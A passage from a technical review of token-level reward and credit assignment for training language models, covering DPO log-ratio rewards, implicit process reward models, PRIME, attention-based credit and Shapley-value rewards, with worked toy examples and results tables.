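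Length may explain part of the Arena-Hard difference, since these scores aren't corrected for it. The Llama-3 model's Arena-Hard answers were 21% longer after training with token rewards than with whole-text rewards. The table also gives only one score per setting, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

A control experiment on Phi3-mini used the segment-level network but gave the average of its rewards at the end of the text. The trained model scored 27.15% on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.9% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. So the improvement came from giving rewards during the text, not from the segment-level network evaluating whole texts better.

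That improvement could still come from a wider spread in total reward rather than from accurate credit. After normalisation, a whole-text reward has a standard deviation of about 1. If an answer has 30 segments with independent rewards on the same scale, their total has a standard deviation of about 5.5. With the same penalty for drifting from the reference model, the policy has more to gain from pursuing the reward. A whole-text run with a proportionally weaker penalty would help separate the two effects.

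Yin and colleagues also tried using an ordinary whole-text reward model to provide segment rewards. The answers shrank to about a third of their usual length, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 14.39%, below the starting model's. A reward model trained only on finished texts can't simply be applied to segments, though a later section covers methods that use differences between its scores.

It's less clear that the entropy rule finds the right boundaries. Yin and colleagues compared it with splitting at punctuation, which scored 25.56% on AlpacaEval 2 and 32.8% on Arena-Hard with Phi3-mini. They call the resulting pieces sentences and treat them as coarser than their own segments, but they also split at commas and colons, so many of the pieces were probably no longer than the segments. If so, the position of the boundaries matters as well as the size of the pieces. *Adaptive Segment-level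 Reward* (2024) describes a rule that instead divides a text according to its token rewards, partly so that harmless tokens in rejected answers, such as those in a correctly quoted proverb, aren't treated as errors.

Segments have also worked well without a learned reward. Guo et al. (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, estimate each segment's advantage by sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they report accuracy 6 to 12 percentage points higher than with PPO or GRPO.

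## Token rewards as probability ratios between two language models

The token scores of Yang et al. come from a reward network that is separate from the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one language model as both the policy and the reward model. It trains the model directly on preferences between whole texts. Each token's reward then comes from comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the model before training.

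### The reward inside a preference-trained model

Ordinary training from human feedback maximises a learned reward minus a penalty, of weight $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr).$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula again, except that a text's probability now also depends on how likely the reference model was to write it. Solving for the reward gives

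$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^W \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^W \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^L \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^L \mid x)}\right),$$

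where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

A token has a positive reward if training made it more likely. But the 2023 derivation treated the whole response as a single action, so it gave no reason to think the terms for individual tokens were meaningful.

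### Each term as a reward plus a change in value

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated the derivation token by token. Suppose the raters' preferences come from unknown token rewards $r(s,a)$ that add up to the quality of a text. Give every finished text a value of zero, and define the soft value of an unfinished one as

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V(s+a)}{\beta}\right).$$

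As in the taxi model, the value counts every possible continuation, but here each continuation counts in proportion to its probability under the reference model. The policy that does best on total reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V(s+a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

and the definition of $V(s)$ makes these probabilities sum to one. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the main result:

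$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s+a) - V(s).$$

The ratio for each token is its true reward plus a potential-based shaping term. In the sum over a whole text, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total true reward minus $V$ of the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share that prompt, so the ratios predict the same preferences as the true rewards, and the token-level derivation gives the same DPO loss.

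If the only true reward is a score at the end, the ratio for every token before the last one is $V(s+a) - V(s)$, which is how much the token improved the outlook. This is close to how RUDDER aims to divide the reward, but the soft value gives more weight to the best continuations and is calculated as if the reference model writes the rest of the text.

The raters' own token rewards remain unknown, because rewards that differ only by shaping lead to the same $\pi^*$ and so to the same ratios. DPO can pick out one of these equivalent rewards because next-token probabilities must sum to one after every prefix, so an arbitrary constant can't be added at any step.

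### Four answers with invented scores

In this example, the prompt is "The food was", and the reference model gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 at both steps. With $\beta = 1$ and the finished answers scored as in the table, the soft value is 0.69 after "not", 1.39 after "very" and 1.10 for the prompt.

| Answer | Score | First token: probability, reward | Second token: probability, reward | Total reward |
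|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1.10 | 0.33, −0.41 | 0.75, 0.41 | 0.00 |
| not great | 0 | 0.33, −0.41 | 0.25, −0.69 | −1.10 |
| very good | 1.95 | 0.67, 0.29 | 0.875, 0.56 | 0.85 |
| very bad | 0 | 0.67, 0.29 | 0.125, −1.39 | −1.10 |

The probabilities are those of the optimal policy, and each total is the score minus 1.10. "Bad" has a reward of 0.41 after "not" and −1.39 after "very", as expected. "Not" has a negative reward even though "not bad" is a decent answer, because "very" is the more promising first word.

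### What the preferences leave open

The policy in this example has three free probabilities, one for each prefix. There are also three independent differences between the scores of the four answers, so a complete set of preferences would determine every token reward. The two counts match for any tree of texts, because the number of free probabilities is one less than the number of finished texts.

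Real datasets often contain just two answers to a prompt. Suppose raters compare only "very good" and "not bad", and choose "very good" 70% of the time. The model can fit this preference by raising "very" to 0.7 and leaving the second words at 0.5, which gives all the credit to the first word. It can also leave the first words unchanged, raise "good" after "very" to 0.7 and lower "bad" after "not" to 0.3. The loss is the same, but the second word now gets all the credit. The second solution also makes "not great" more than twice as likely as "not bad", although no rater compared them.

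The theorem therefore supports the split of reward among tokens only if the policy is optimal for the raters' preferences and the data covers enough texts to determine the policy. Otherwise training constrains only the differences in total reward between texts in the training data. The split among tokens then depends on how the network generalises from other prompts, as it did in Yang et al.'s work. Rafailov and colleagues accept this in part, noting that the training data determines how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

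Rafailov and colleagues offer a handful of examples as evidence that the division is sensible. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post whose writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed the offer in the summary to 250,000 and the job to a management position, then coloured each token by its reward. Both errors stood out in the colouring, and little changed elsewhere. However, both errors are glaring, and Rafailov and colleagues call the result qualitative and ask for larger studies.

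They also tested the rewards by searching for texts that score well on them. A text that is likely under the DPO model has a high reward after the penalty, so they used beam search, which extends several unfinished texts at once and looks for the most probable one. With five beams, GPT-4 chose the model's summaries over the dataset's preferred ones 10 to 15% more often than without the search. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, which suggests the search had begun to exploit errors in the reward.

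The average reward over tokens that the reference model would write is $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. A slightly negative reward is therefore normal for an acceptable token, and using the rewards to find mistakes requires a threshold below zero.

### Passing DPO's ratios to PPO

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) train one model with DPO and then run PPO with that model's token ratios as the reward, so PPO receives a signal at every token instead of only at the end. They call this method reinforced token optimisation (RTO).

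It isn't obvious why this should improve on the DPO model. If the ratios are the only reward and PPO's penalty has weight $\lambda$, the exact optimum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = \beta$, this is the DPO model. Halving $\lambda$ doubles every log-ratio before normalisation, which in the example raises the probability of "very good" from 0.58 to 0.82. Any gain over DPO must therefore come from a weaker penalty, some additional reward, or the training process. DPO learns from a fixed set of texts, while PPO trains on text generated by the current policy, including answers to new prompts. The same argument applied to rewards read from imitators, and the same risk applies here, because the ratios are least reliable on texts unlike those in the preference data.

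### Training the ratio on right-or-wrong labels

Mathematics problems usually come with a correct answer instead of preferences. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train the same ratio on such labels. With $r_\theta(y)$ for the total log-ratio times $\beta$, and $l = 1$ for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$-\,l \log \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(y)\bigr) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1 - \sigma(r_\theta(y))\bigr).$$

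This is the usual cross-entropy loss for a classifier, except that the classifier's output is a ratio of two language models' probabilities. The output therefore splits into one term per token, and adding up the terms in a step gives that step's reward. The aim is to train a process reward model without step labels. The main alternative, Math-Shepherd, labels a step by having a model finish the solution from there several times. Ten steps with eight attempts each require 80 extra solutions per problem.

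Yuan and colleagues prove that the token rewards up to step $t$ add up to

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_{\le t})}\bigl[\exp\bigl(r_\theta(y)/\beta\bigr)\bigr],$$

a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the reference model might finish. The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one, so it holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the scores of unfinished solutions agree with the model's own scores for finished ones. Whether those final scores track correctness depends entirely on training.

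They also show that $q_t$ lies between the average of the final scores and their maximum. They consider the average too pessimistic, since a weak model often fails from a good position, and the maximum too optimistic. But an estimate between two biased ones can still be inaccurate, and a small $\beta$ puts $q_t$ near the maximum. If half the continuations scored 1 and half scored 0, $q_t$ would be 0.97 at the $\beta = 0.05$ they used.

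Switching from preferences to labels also has a drawback, because $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. For each problem, $\exp(r_\theta(y)/\beta)$ must average exactly 1 over the reference model's solutions. If the reference model solves a problem half the time and all its correct solutions get the same score, that score can be at most $\beta \log 2$, or 0.035, which the classifier converts to a 50.9% probability of being correct. The model can exceed this limit on individual training solutions, because each one is extremely improbable, but not on all the correct solutions the reference model could write. Scores for wrong solutions have no lower limit, so the model can still rank solutions correctly without assigning them accurate probabilities.

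Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems, and the scorer was trained starting from the same model. The scorer was tested by best-of-N selection on MATH-500, where one of three models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem and the scorer picked the one whose lowest step reward was highest. The table averages accuracy over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions. KTO and NCA are two other losses that use the same ratio.

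| Method of choosing a solution | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, no scorer | 39.1 |
| AutoPSV, which trains on step labels from a learned predictor | 45.7 |
| Log-probability under the untrained Llama model | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same problems and solutions | 47.8 |
| Best of six existing open reward models | 49.1 |
| Ratio trained with KTO | 45.7 |
| Ratio trained with cross-entropy | 48.4 |
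| Ratio trained with NCA | 49.4 |
| Ratio trained with DPO on right-wrong pairs | 50.4 |

The cross-entropy version scored slightly higher than Math-Shepherd, which required 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training. However, using the untrained model's log-probabilities already gave more than half of the gain over a single attempt, and KTO added no further gain. Leaving the reference model out of the DPO scorer at test time did not hurt its performance, which is odd if the ratio to the reference model is what assigns credit.

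The scorer trained with cross-entropy also did worse with large numbers of candidates. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions, accuracy fell from 70.6% with 4 candidates to 67.2% with 64. On average, this scorer did worse than a majority vote over final answers, although using its scores to weight the votes gave the best results. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results, but Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy.

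The result that fits the theory worst is the scorers' own accuracy at solving problems. The original Llama model solved 45.2% of MATH-500, but it solved 25.8% after training with DPO and 28.6% after training with cross-entropy. The ratio can be interpreted as a reward plus a change in value because the derivation assumes that the trained model is the best policy for that reward. If the reward is meant to be correctness, a model that has lost this much accuracy is clearly not the best policy. Its ratios can still rank finished solutions well, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they divide credit correctly among the tokens.

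### Updating the ratio while the policy learns

A frozen scorer becomes less reliable as the policy starts to write differently, which is why Yang et al. kept retraining theirs. PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), does the same for the ratio. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer methods, describes each round:

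1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks them right or wrong.
2. The reward model trains on those solutions with the cross-entropy loss.
3. The log-ratio between the reward model and the reference model gives a reward for each token.
4. The policy trains on the sum of the token rewards still to come plus the checker's verdict, after subtracting a baseline computed from the other solutions to the same problem.

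The checker's verdicts are the only labels, so updating the reward model takes computation but no human effort. The survey also describes a rival method, PURE, whose designers object to the summing in step 4. Learned step rewards contain errors, and adding up many such rewards lets a policy gain from any step whose reward is too high.

The PRIME results available here come from Wu and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline for their own method, rePIRL, using PRIME's default settings where these were available. On the maths averages given earlier, PRIME narrowly beat plain RLOO with the 4B model but lost to it with the 3B model. The largest gap with the 3B model was on MATH-500, where PRIME scored 56.2 and RLOO 63.6. The 4B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 27.0 to 19.0 after training with PRIME. Training the 3B model on maths took 14.6 hours with PRIME and 13.3 with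 rePIRL. These runs were small, so they are weak evidence of how PRIME performs at the scale and settings its designers chose.

Wu and colleagues also object in principle that PRIME can use one ratio to reward both the steps and the outcome only if the outcome reward is the total reward for the whole text and each step's reward equals the change in value it causes. They consider both assumptions strong, especially the first. If the label records only whether the final answer is right, PRIME just divides the reward for correctness among the steps and gives no credit for anything else worth rewarding, such as a concise argument.

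This description is fair, but it is a criticism only if the developer wants something besides correct answers. The token rewards in a return-preserving split are supposed to add up to the outcome. The second assumption also follows from the derivation, up to the difference between soft and ordinary values, when the only true reward comes at the end and the reward model has reached its optimum. It is doubtful that PRIME's reward model reaches that optimum, because the optimum shifts as the policy changes.

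The ratio omits the term with $Z(x)$, and a related complaint is that this makes it a biased reward for policy training. The term is the same for every solution to a problem, so comparing each solution with the others removes it. The omission matters more in training the reward model, where minimizing the cross-entropy loss requires confident scores that the ratio can't give to most correct solutions of an easy problem. PRIME may limit this effect by discarding problems that the policy solves more than 80% or less than 20% of the time.

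### Whether the ratios find the errors

Picking the best of 64 solutions tests only the total score given to each solution. A scorer can do this well while giving its lowest score to a correct step, and Yuan and colleagues did not check whether the lowest-scoring step was the one with the mistake.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a more direct test on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or report that there isn't one. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. Nikulkov's own method, TCRM, trains an ordinary reward model to predict its final score at every token.

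| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio trained with DPO, 8B | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Ratio trained with cross-entropy, 8B | 67.6 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| TCRM, 8B | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained on step labels, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The ratios locate errors fairly well on school problems, even though their models were trained without step labels, but they usually fail on competition problems. The model trained on step labels is far better, but it is also nine times larger, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the labels. TCRM's lead of 1.7 points over the DPO ratio comes mostly from OlympiadBench.

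A second experiment by Nikulkov measures the quality of the partial scores separately from that of the total. Nikulkov trained several kinds of reward model on the same preference data, about 80,000 pairs with a tenth held out for testing. Each model was then tested on picking the better of two responses, given either the whole texts or only the first half of each.

| Starting model and method | Whole text (%) | First half (%) |
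|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reward model | 92.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO ratio | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TCRM | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, ordinary reward model | 93.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, DPO ratio | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, TCRM | 93.6 | 88.9 |

Halfway through a response, the ordinary Llama reward model is barely better than chance, while the ratio is right four times in five. This agrees with the result that partial sums of the ratio are forecasts of the total. But the total is 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary reward model's, and when it is wrong, some of the token rewards must be wrong too. The total's accuracy also stopped improving once the models reached a moderate size. Among the Qwen3 models, it rose from 78.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 83.3% at 4 billion, but was 82.6% at 32 billion.

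*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) tested a similar ratio without a trained reward model, weighting each token by the absolute log-ratio between the policy in training and its starting point. The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. The weights were so uneven that the effective number of tokens receiving credit was about 5% of each solution. Accuracy on 200 maths problems was 56.5%, against 62.0% with equal weights, but this difference of 11 problems comes from a single run and could be chance. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, which in DPO's ratio separates the tokens to encourage from those to avoid.

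Zhang classifies policy ratios as model-dependent proxies unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when the text continues. For a maths solution, this would mean completing it many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, then comparing the change in success rate with the step's ratio. This would take a lot of compute, but it would measure credit directly, including for steps that help, whereas ProcessBench covers only the first mistake.

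## Dividing a trained scorer's verdict among the tokens

To get the log-ratios in the last section, developers have to train a language model on preferences or labels, but many already have a scorer that judges finished texts well. The methods in this section leave that scorer unchanged and divide its score among the tokens according to how much each token seems to have influenced the score.

Some of these methods estimate a token's influence from attention weights, while others remove tokens and measure how much the score changes. Most scorers are transformers, which process a text in layers. Each layer updates the representation of a token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights.

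### Finding the style words with one attention head

Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, worked on style transfer, rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its content. For example, "the pizza was rather bland" might become "the pizza was quite delicious". They used sentences labelled by style, such as positive or negative, but not pairs with the same content in both styles. They cite Shi et al. as an inspiration for rewarding every token, but did not use inverse reinforcement learning. Their style reward comes from a classifier built on BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once.

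A BERT classifier has many attention heads, and only some of them may have anything to do with style. Upadhyay and colleagues chose one with a deletion test:

1. For each head, rank the words of a test sentence by their attention weights.
2. Delete the top fraction $\lambda$ of the words.
3. Run the classifier again and record how much its score changes.
4. Keep the head whose deletions change the score most.

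During training, the classifier reads each finished sentence $y$ and gives the probability $P(\text{target} \mid y)$ that it has the target style. The style reward for a token is

$$r_{\text{style}}(a_t) = \begin{cases} P(\text{target} \mid y) - 0.5 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is in the top fraction } \lambda \text{ for the chosen head,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The invented classifier from the first section scores "The food was not bad" at 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.4$, two of the five words count as style words. If they are "not" and "bad", each gets a reward of 0.2. A ten-word sentence with the same score would have four style words and twice the total reward, so the split does not preserve the return.

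The style reward alone would let the policy answer every negative sentence with "delicious", so Upadhyay and colleagues added two more rewards. The content reward applies only to words outside the top fraction, because style words have to change. It checks each word, and the pairs and triples that begin or end with it, against the nearby words of the source sentence. The reward is the average of these checks, counting 1 for a match and −1 for a failure. A sentence can share many words with its source and still read badly, so the fluency reward scores every word by the probability a separate language model gives it. The total reward weights style by 2, content by 1 and fluency by 0.5.

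The policy gradient then uses only each token's own reward, minus a constant baseline. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that rewards for individual tokens have already solved credit assignment, so later rewards are unnecessary. But without later rewards, the policy no longer maximises the total reward of the sentence. A likely word earns its full fluency reward even if it leads to a clumsy ending. The style reward is less affected, since it uses the probability for the finished sentence, but a word outside the top fraction gets no style credit for making a good later word possible. Fluency rewards are always positive, so adding them up would favour longer sentences, and ignoring later rewards avoids this.

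### Results on style transfer

Before reinforcement learning, Upadhyay and colleagues trained the policy on sentence pairs produced by earlier style-transfer systems. Crowd workers rated rewrites from 1 to 5 for style, content and fluency, and a rewrite counted as a success if it scored at least 4 on all three. The table covers sentiment in Yelp reviews and formality in online answers. The second row uses sampled continuations, as SeqGAN did.

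| Method | Yelp success | Formality success |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24% | 13% |
| Rewards from sampled continuations | 29% | 17% |
| Token rewards with raw attention weights | 42% | 37% |
| Token rewards with selected style words | 48% | 40% |

Token rewards also sped up training. On Yelp, the policy reached its peak reward after 25,000 training episodes, compared with 74,000 with sampled continuations. On formality, it took 40,000 instead of 83,000. Training ran 4 times faster on Yelp and 10 times faster on formality, where the sentences are longer.

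Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the difference to accurate token rewards because, they report, everything else was the same. But the version with sampled continuations applied both the style and content rewards to every word, so it penalised the policy for changing the words that carry the style. Removing this conflict probably explains some of the gain from 29% to 48%. The version with raw attention weights, which keeps a softer form of the separation between style and content, still reached 42%.

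The starting model also mattered a lot. A policy that had only learned to copy its input rose from 2% to 14% on Yelp, while the best starting model rose from 36% to 60%. In a separate round of ratings, the policy trained from the best starting model succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 81% for human rewrites.

### Attention weights from a reward model

Chan and colleagues extended the idea to reward models trained on human preferences. Their method, attention-based credit, takes the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, averaged over all heads. It uses the weights at the final token, because the model computes the score from that token's representation. After rescaling, the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1 over the tokens that the policy wrote. The reward for token $t$ of a text with score $R$ is

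$$\hat r_t = \beta\, \alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\, R \cdot \mathbb{1}[t = T],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives back the single final reward, and $\beta = 1$ pays everything according to attention. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method adds almost no cost. It does require the policy and the reward model to break text into the same tokens.

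In the example, suppose the attention weights are 0.3 for "not" and 0.7 for "bad". With $\beta = 1$, "not" gets 0.21 and "bad" gets 0.49.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total. Chan and colleagues concede that good and bad parts of a text get the same treatment if the reward model attends to both. The sign itself is also arbitrary, because a reward model's scores are defined only up to an added constant. If we subtract 1 from every score, the score for "not bad" falls from 0.7 to −0.3. Its words then get −0.09 and −0.21, so "bad" goes from getting most of the credit to getting most of the blame.

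### Three experiments and a failed replication

Chan and colleagues tested the method with PPO on three tasks. GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) learned to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model learned to give helpful answers. The control gave every token an equal share of the reward. The table shows the average reward during training with 95% confidence intervals.

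| Task | Single final reward | Even split | Attention split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Helpful answers | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

The attention split clearly helped on film reviews, where it reached the single reward's best level in fewer than half the steps. Its benefit on summaries is less clear because the intervals overlap. On helpful answers, the even split achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain without information about which tokens mattered. An AI judge preferred the attention-split answers to the single-reward answers 69.3% of the time, but this comparison did not include the even split.

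When Chan and colleagues forced the policy to write longer reviews, training with a single reward at the end often collapsed, while all the methods that gave rewards along the way, including the even split, remained stable. Much of the benefit on long texts may therefore come from giving rewards earlier, whichever tokens receive them. However, they did not tune the single-reward version for long texts.

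One variant used attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. On film reviews, it did slightly better than splitting the reward evenly and about as well as giving a single reward. Weights that reflect only a token's general importance in the text did not produce the advantage on that task, so the advantage seems to depend on the reward model's weights.

*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, an anonymous journal submission that proposes a competing method, reports much worse results for the attention split. On question answering, a LLaMA-7B model started with an average reward of −1.85 and reached 1.46 with ordinary PPO, but only −0.43 with the attention split. With Llama 3 8B, the attention split ended slightly below the starting model. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, and the submission's tables contain at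 least one error: the Llama 3 reward scores for summaries are identical to those for question answering. Still, the result casts doubt on whether attention reliably shows which tokens deserve credit on new tasks.

### Whether the best policy stays the same

Chan and colleagues claim that their split leaves the best policy unchanged, and they present it as potential-based shaping. Their potential for an unfinished text is

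$$\Phi(s_t) = R \sum_{i < t} \alpha_i ,$$

the credit paid so far. But $R$ is the score of the finished text, and the attention weights also depend on the finished text. The same prefix "The food was not" has one potential if "bad" follows and another if "great" follows. The shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, so it doesn't apply.

The conclusion about the best policy is still correct, for a simpler reason. The weights add up to 1, so the token rewards for every text add up to $R$. Each policy's expected total reward is therefore unchanged, and so is the best policy. This argument also covers $\beta = 1$, which Chan and colleagues exclude from their proposition.

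However, PPO, like most policy-gradient methods, evaluates each token by the rewards from that step onwards, not by the total. This is harmless with a true potential, because shaping then only shifts the baseline. Here, the choice of token also affects the rewards assigned to earlier tokens, which PPO does not count when it evaluates that choice.

Suppose "The food was not awful" scores 0.65 and "The food was not bad" scores 0.7, and the attention weights in the first sentence are 0.1 for "not" and 0.9 for "awful". After "not", the word "awful" earns $0.9 \times 0.65 = 0.585$, while "bad" earns 0.49. At this step the learner prefers "awful", although it leads to the lower score, because a larger share of the credit for "not bad" goes to "not". If $\beta$ is below about a third, the final reward is large enough to make the learner prefer "bad".

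A learner could avoid the problem by using the total reward at every step, but then every token would have the same multiplier and splitting the reward would make no difference. A split that depends on later words can therefore preserve the best policy in theory and still push training away from it.

### Removing words from the example

An attention weight shows how much information the scorer takes from a token, which may differ from how much that token changes the score. The simplest way to measure the change is leave-one-out, which removes a token and records how far the score falls. Without "not", the sentence becomes "The food was bad" and its score falls from 0.7 to 0.05, so "not" gets $0.7 - 0.05 = 0.65$. Without "bad", the score falls to 0.3, so "bad" gets $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.40$.

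The two credits add up to 1.05, more than the whole score, because leave-one-out counts the words' joint effect once for each word.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, remove this double counting. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it to the prompt, taken over every order in which the words can be added one at a time. For example, the prompt "The food was" scores 0.5. If "not" is added first, it changes the score by −0.2, and "bad" then adds 0.4. If "bad" is added first, it changes the score by −0.45, and "not" then adds 0.65. The Shapley values are therefore 0.225 for "not" and −0.025 for "bad".

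| Method | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Shapley values | 0.225 | −0.025 | 0.20 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.2, which is the finished text's score of 0.7 minus the prompt's score of 0.5. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to the prompt, so subtracting it doesn't affect the best policy. The three methods differ in which word they give more credit, and in whether they give "bad" any.

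### Shapley values as training rewards

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, used Shapley values as rewards for training language models. The reward model scores versions of a response in which blanks replace some of the words. For a response with units $1, \ldots, N$, the Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\text{SV}_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

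where $S$ runs over all sets of the other units and $v(S)$ is the score with only the units in $S$ present. Cao, Zhang and colleagues define the score with no units present as 0 instead of using the prompt's score. In the example this adds 0.25 to each word, giving 0.475 and 0.225, so the sign of the credit for "bad" depends on this convention.

An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of units, which is more than a million scores for a response of 20 tokens. To reduce this number, SCAR treats phrases or whole sentences as units instead of tokens in longer texts. It also uses Owen values, an approximation that arranges the units in a hierarchy of groups and adds or removes distant groups as single blocks. The amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of units.

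Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative. One sample review said that some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "deeply powerful and moving story". SCAR gave "disturbing to sit through" a combined reward of −3.2 and "moving" a reward of 4.0. According to Cao, Zhang and colleagues, the attention split gave a lot of the credit to the full stop.

Their experiments used the same three kinds of task as Chan and colleagues, with a smaller model for summaries. The table gives the average reward on test prompts.

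| Task | Single final reward | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

AI judges also preferred SCAR's texts, though by less than the jump in reward on summaries might suggest. They preferred SCAR's summaries to those from a single reward 61.2% of the time and to those from the attention split 60.3% of the time. For helpful answers, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%.

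Cao, Zhang and colleagues found that the even split did worse than a single reward on helpful answers. Chan and colleagues had found the opposite with the same reward model and type of policy. The two groups measured reward at different stages, but the reversal suggests that details of the setup matter as much as the choice of split. Cao, Zhang and colleagues also report a spread of at most 0.01 across five training runs on this task, which is surprisingly small for reinforcement learning.

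On summaries, treating phrases rather than tokens as units gave about the same reward but cut the time for 1,000 training steps from 48 GPU-hours to 7. This comparison used only one run of each. With phrases, SCAR reached a higher reward than the other methods for the same computing time, but it fell behind the attention split when it used tokens.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues describe their rewards as potential-based shaping too, but their proof shows instead that the totals are equal. Like the attention split, SCAR therefore keeps the best policy but can mislead a learner that uses only rewards from the current step onwards. SCAR also needs a scorer that can handle texts full of blanks. A reward model trained on finished answers was trained on few of these, and a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem can't score them at all.

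### Estimating influence with one gradient

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the scorer for every token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate all the changes at once. A scorer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. To remove token $i$, they replace its embedding $\mathbf e_i$ with that of a neutral token, $\mathbf e_\varnothing$. For a small change, the gradient predicts the effect on the score:

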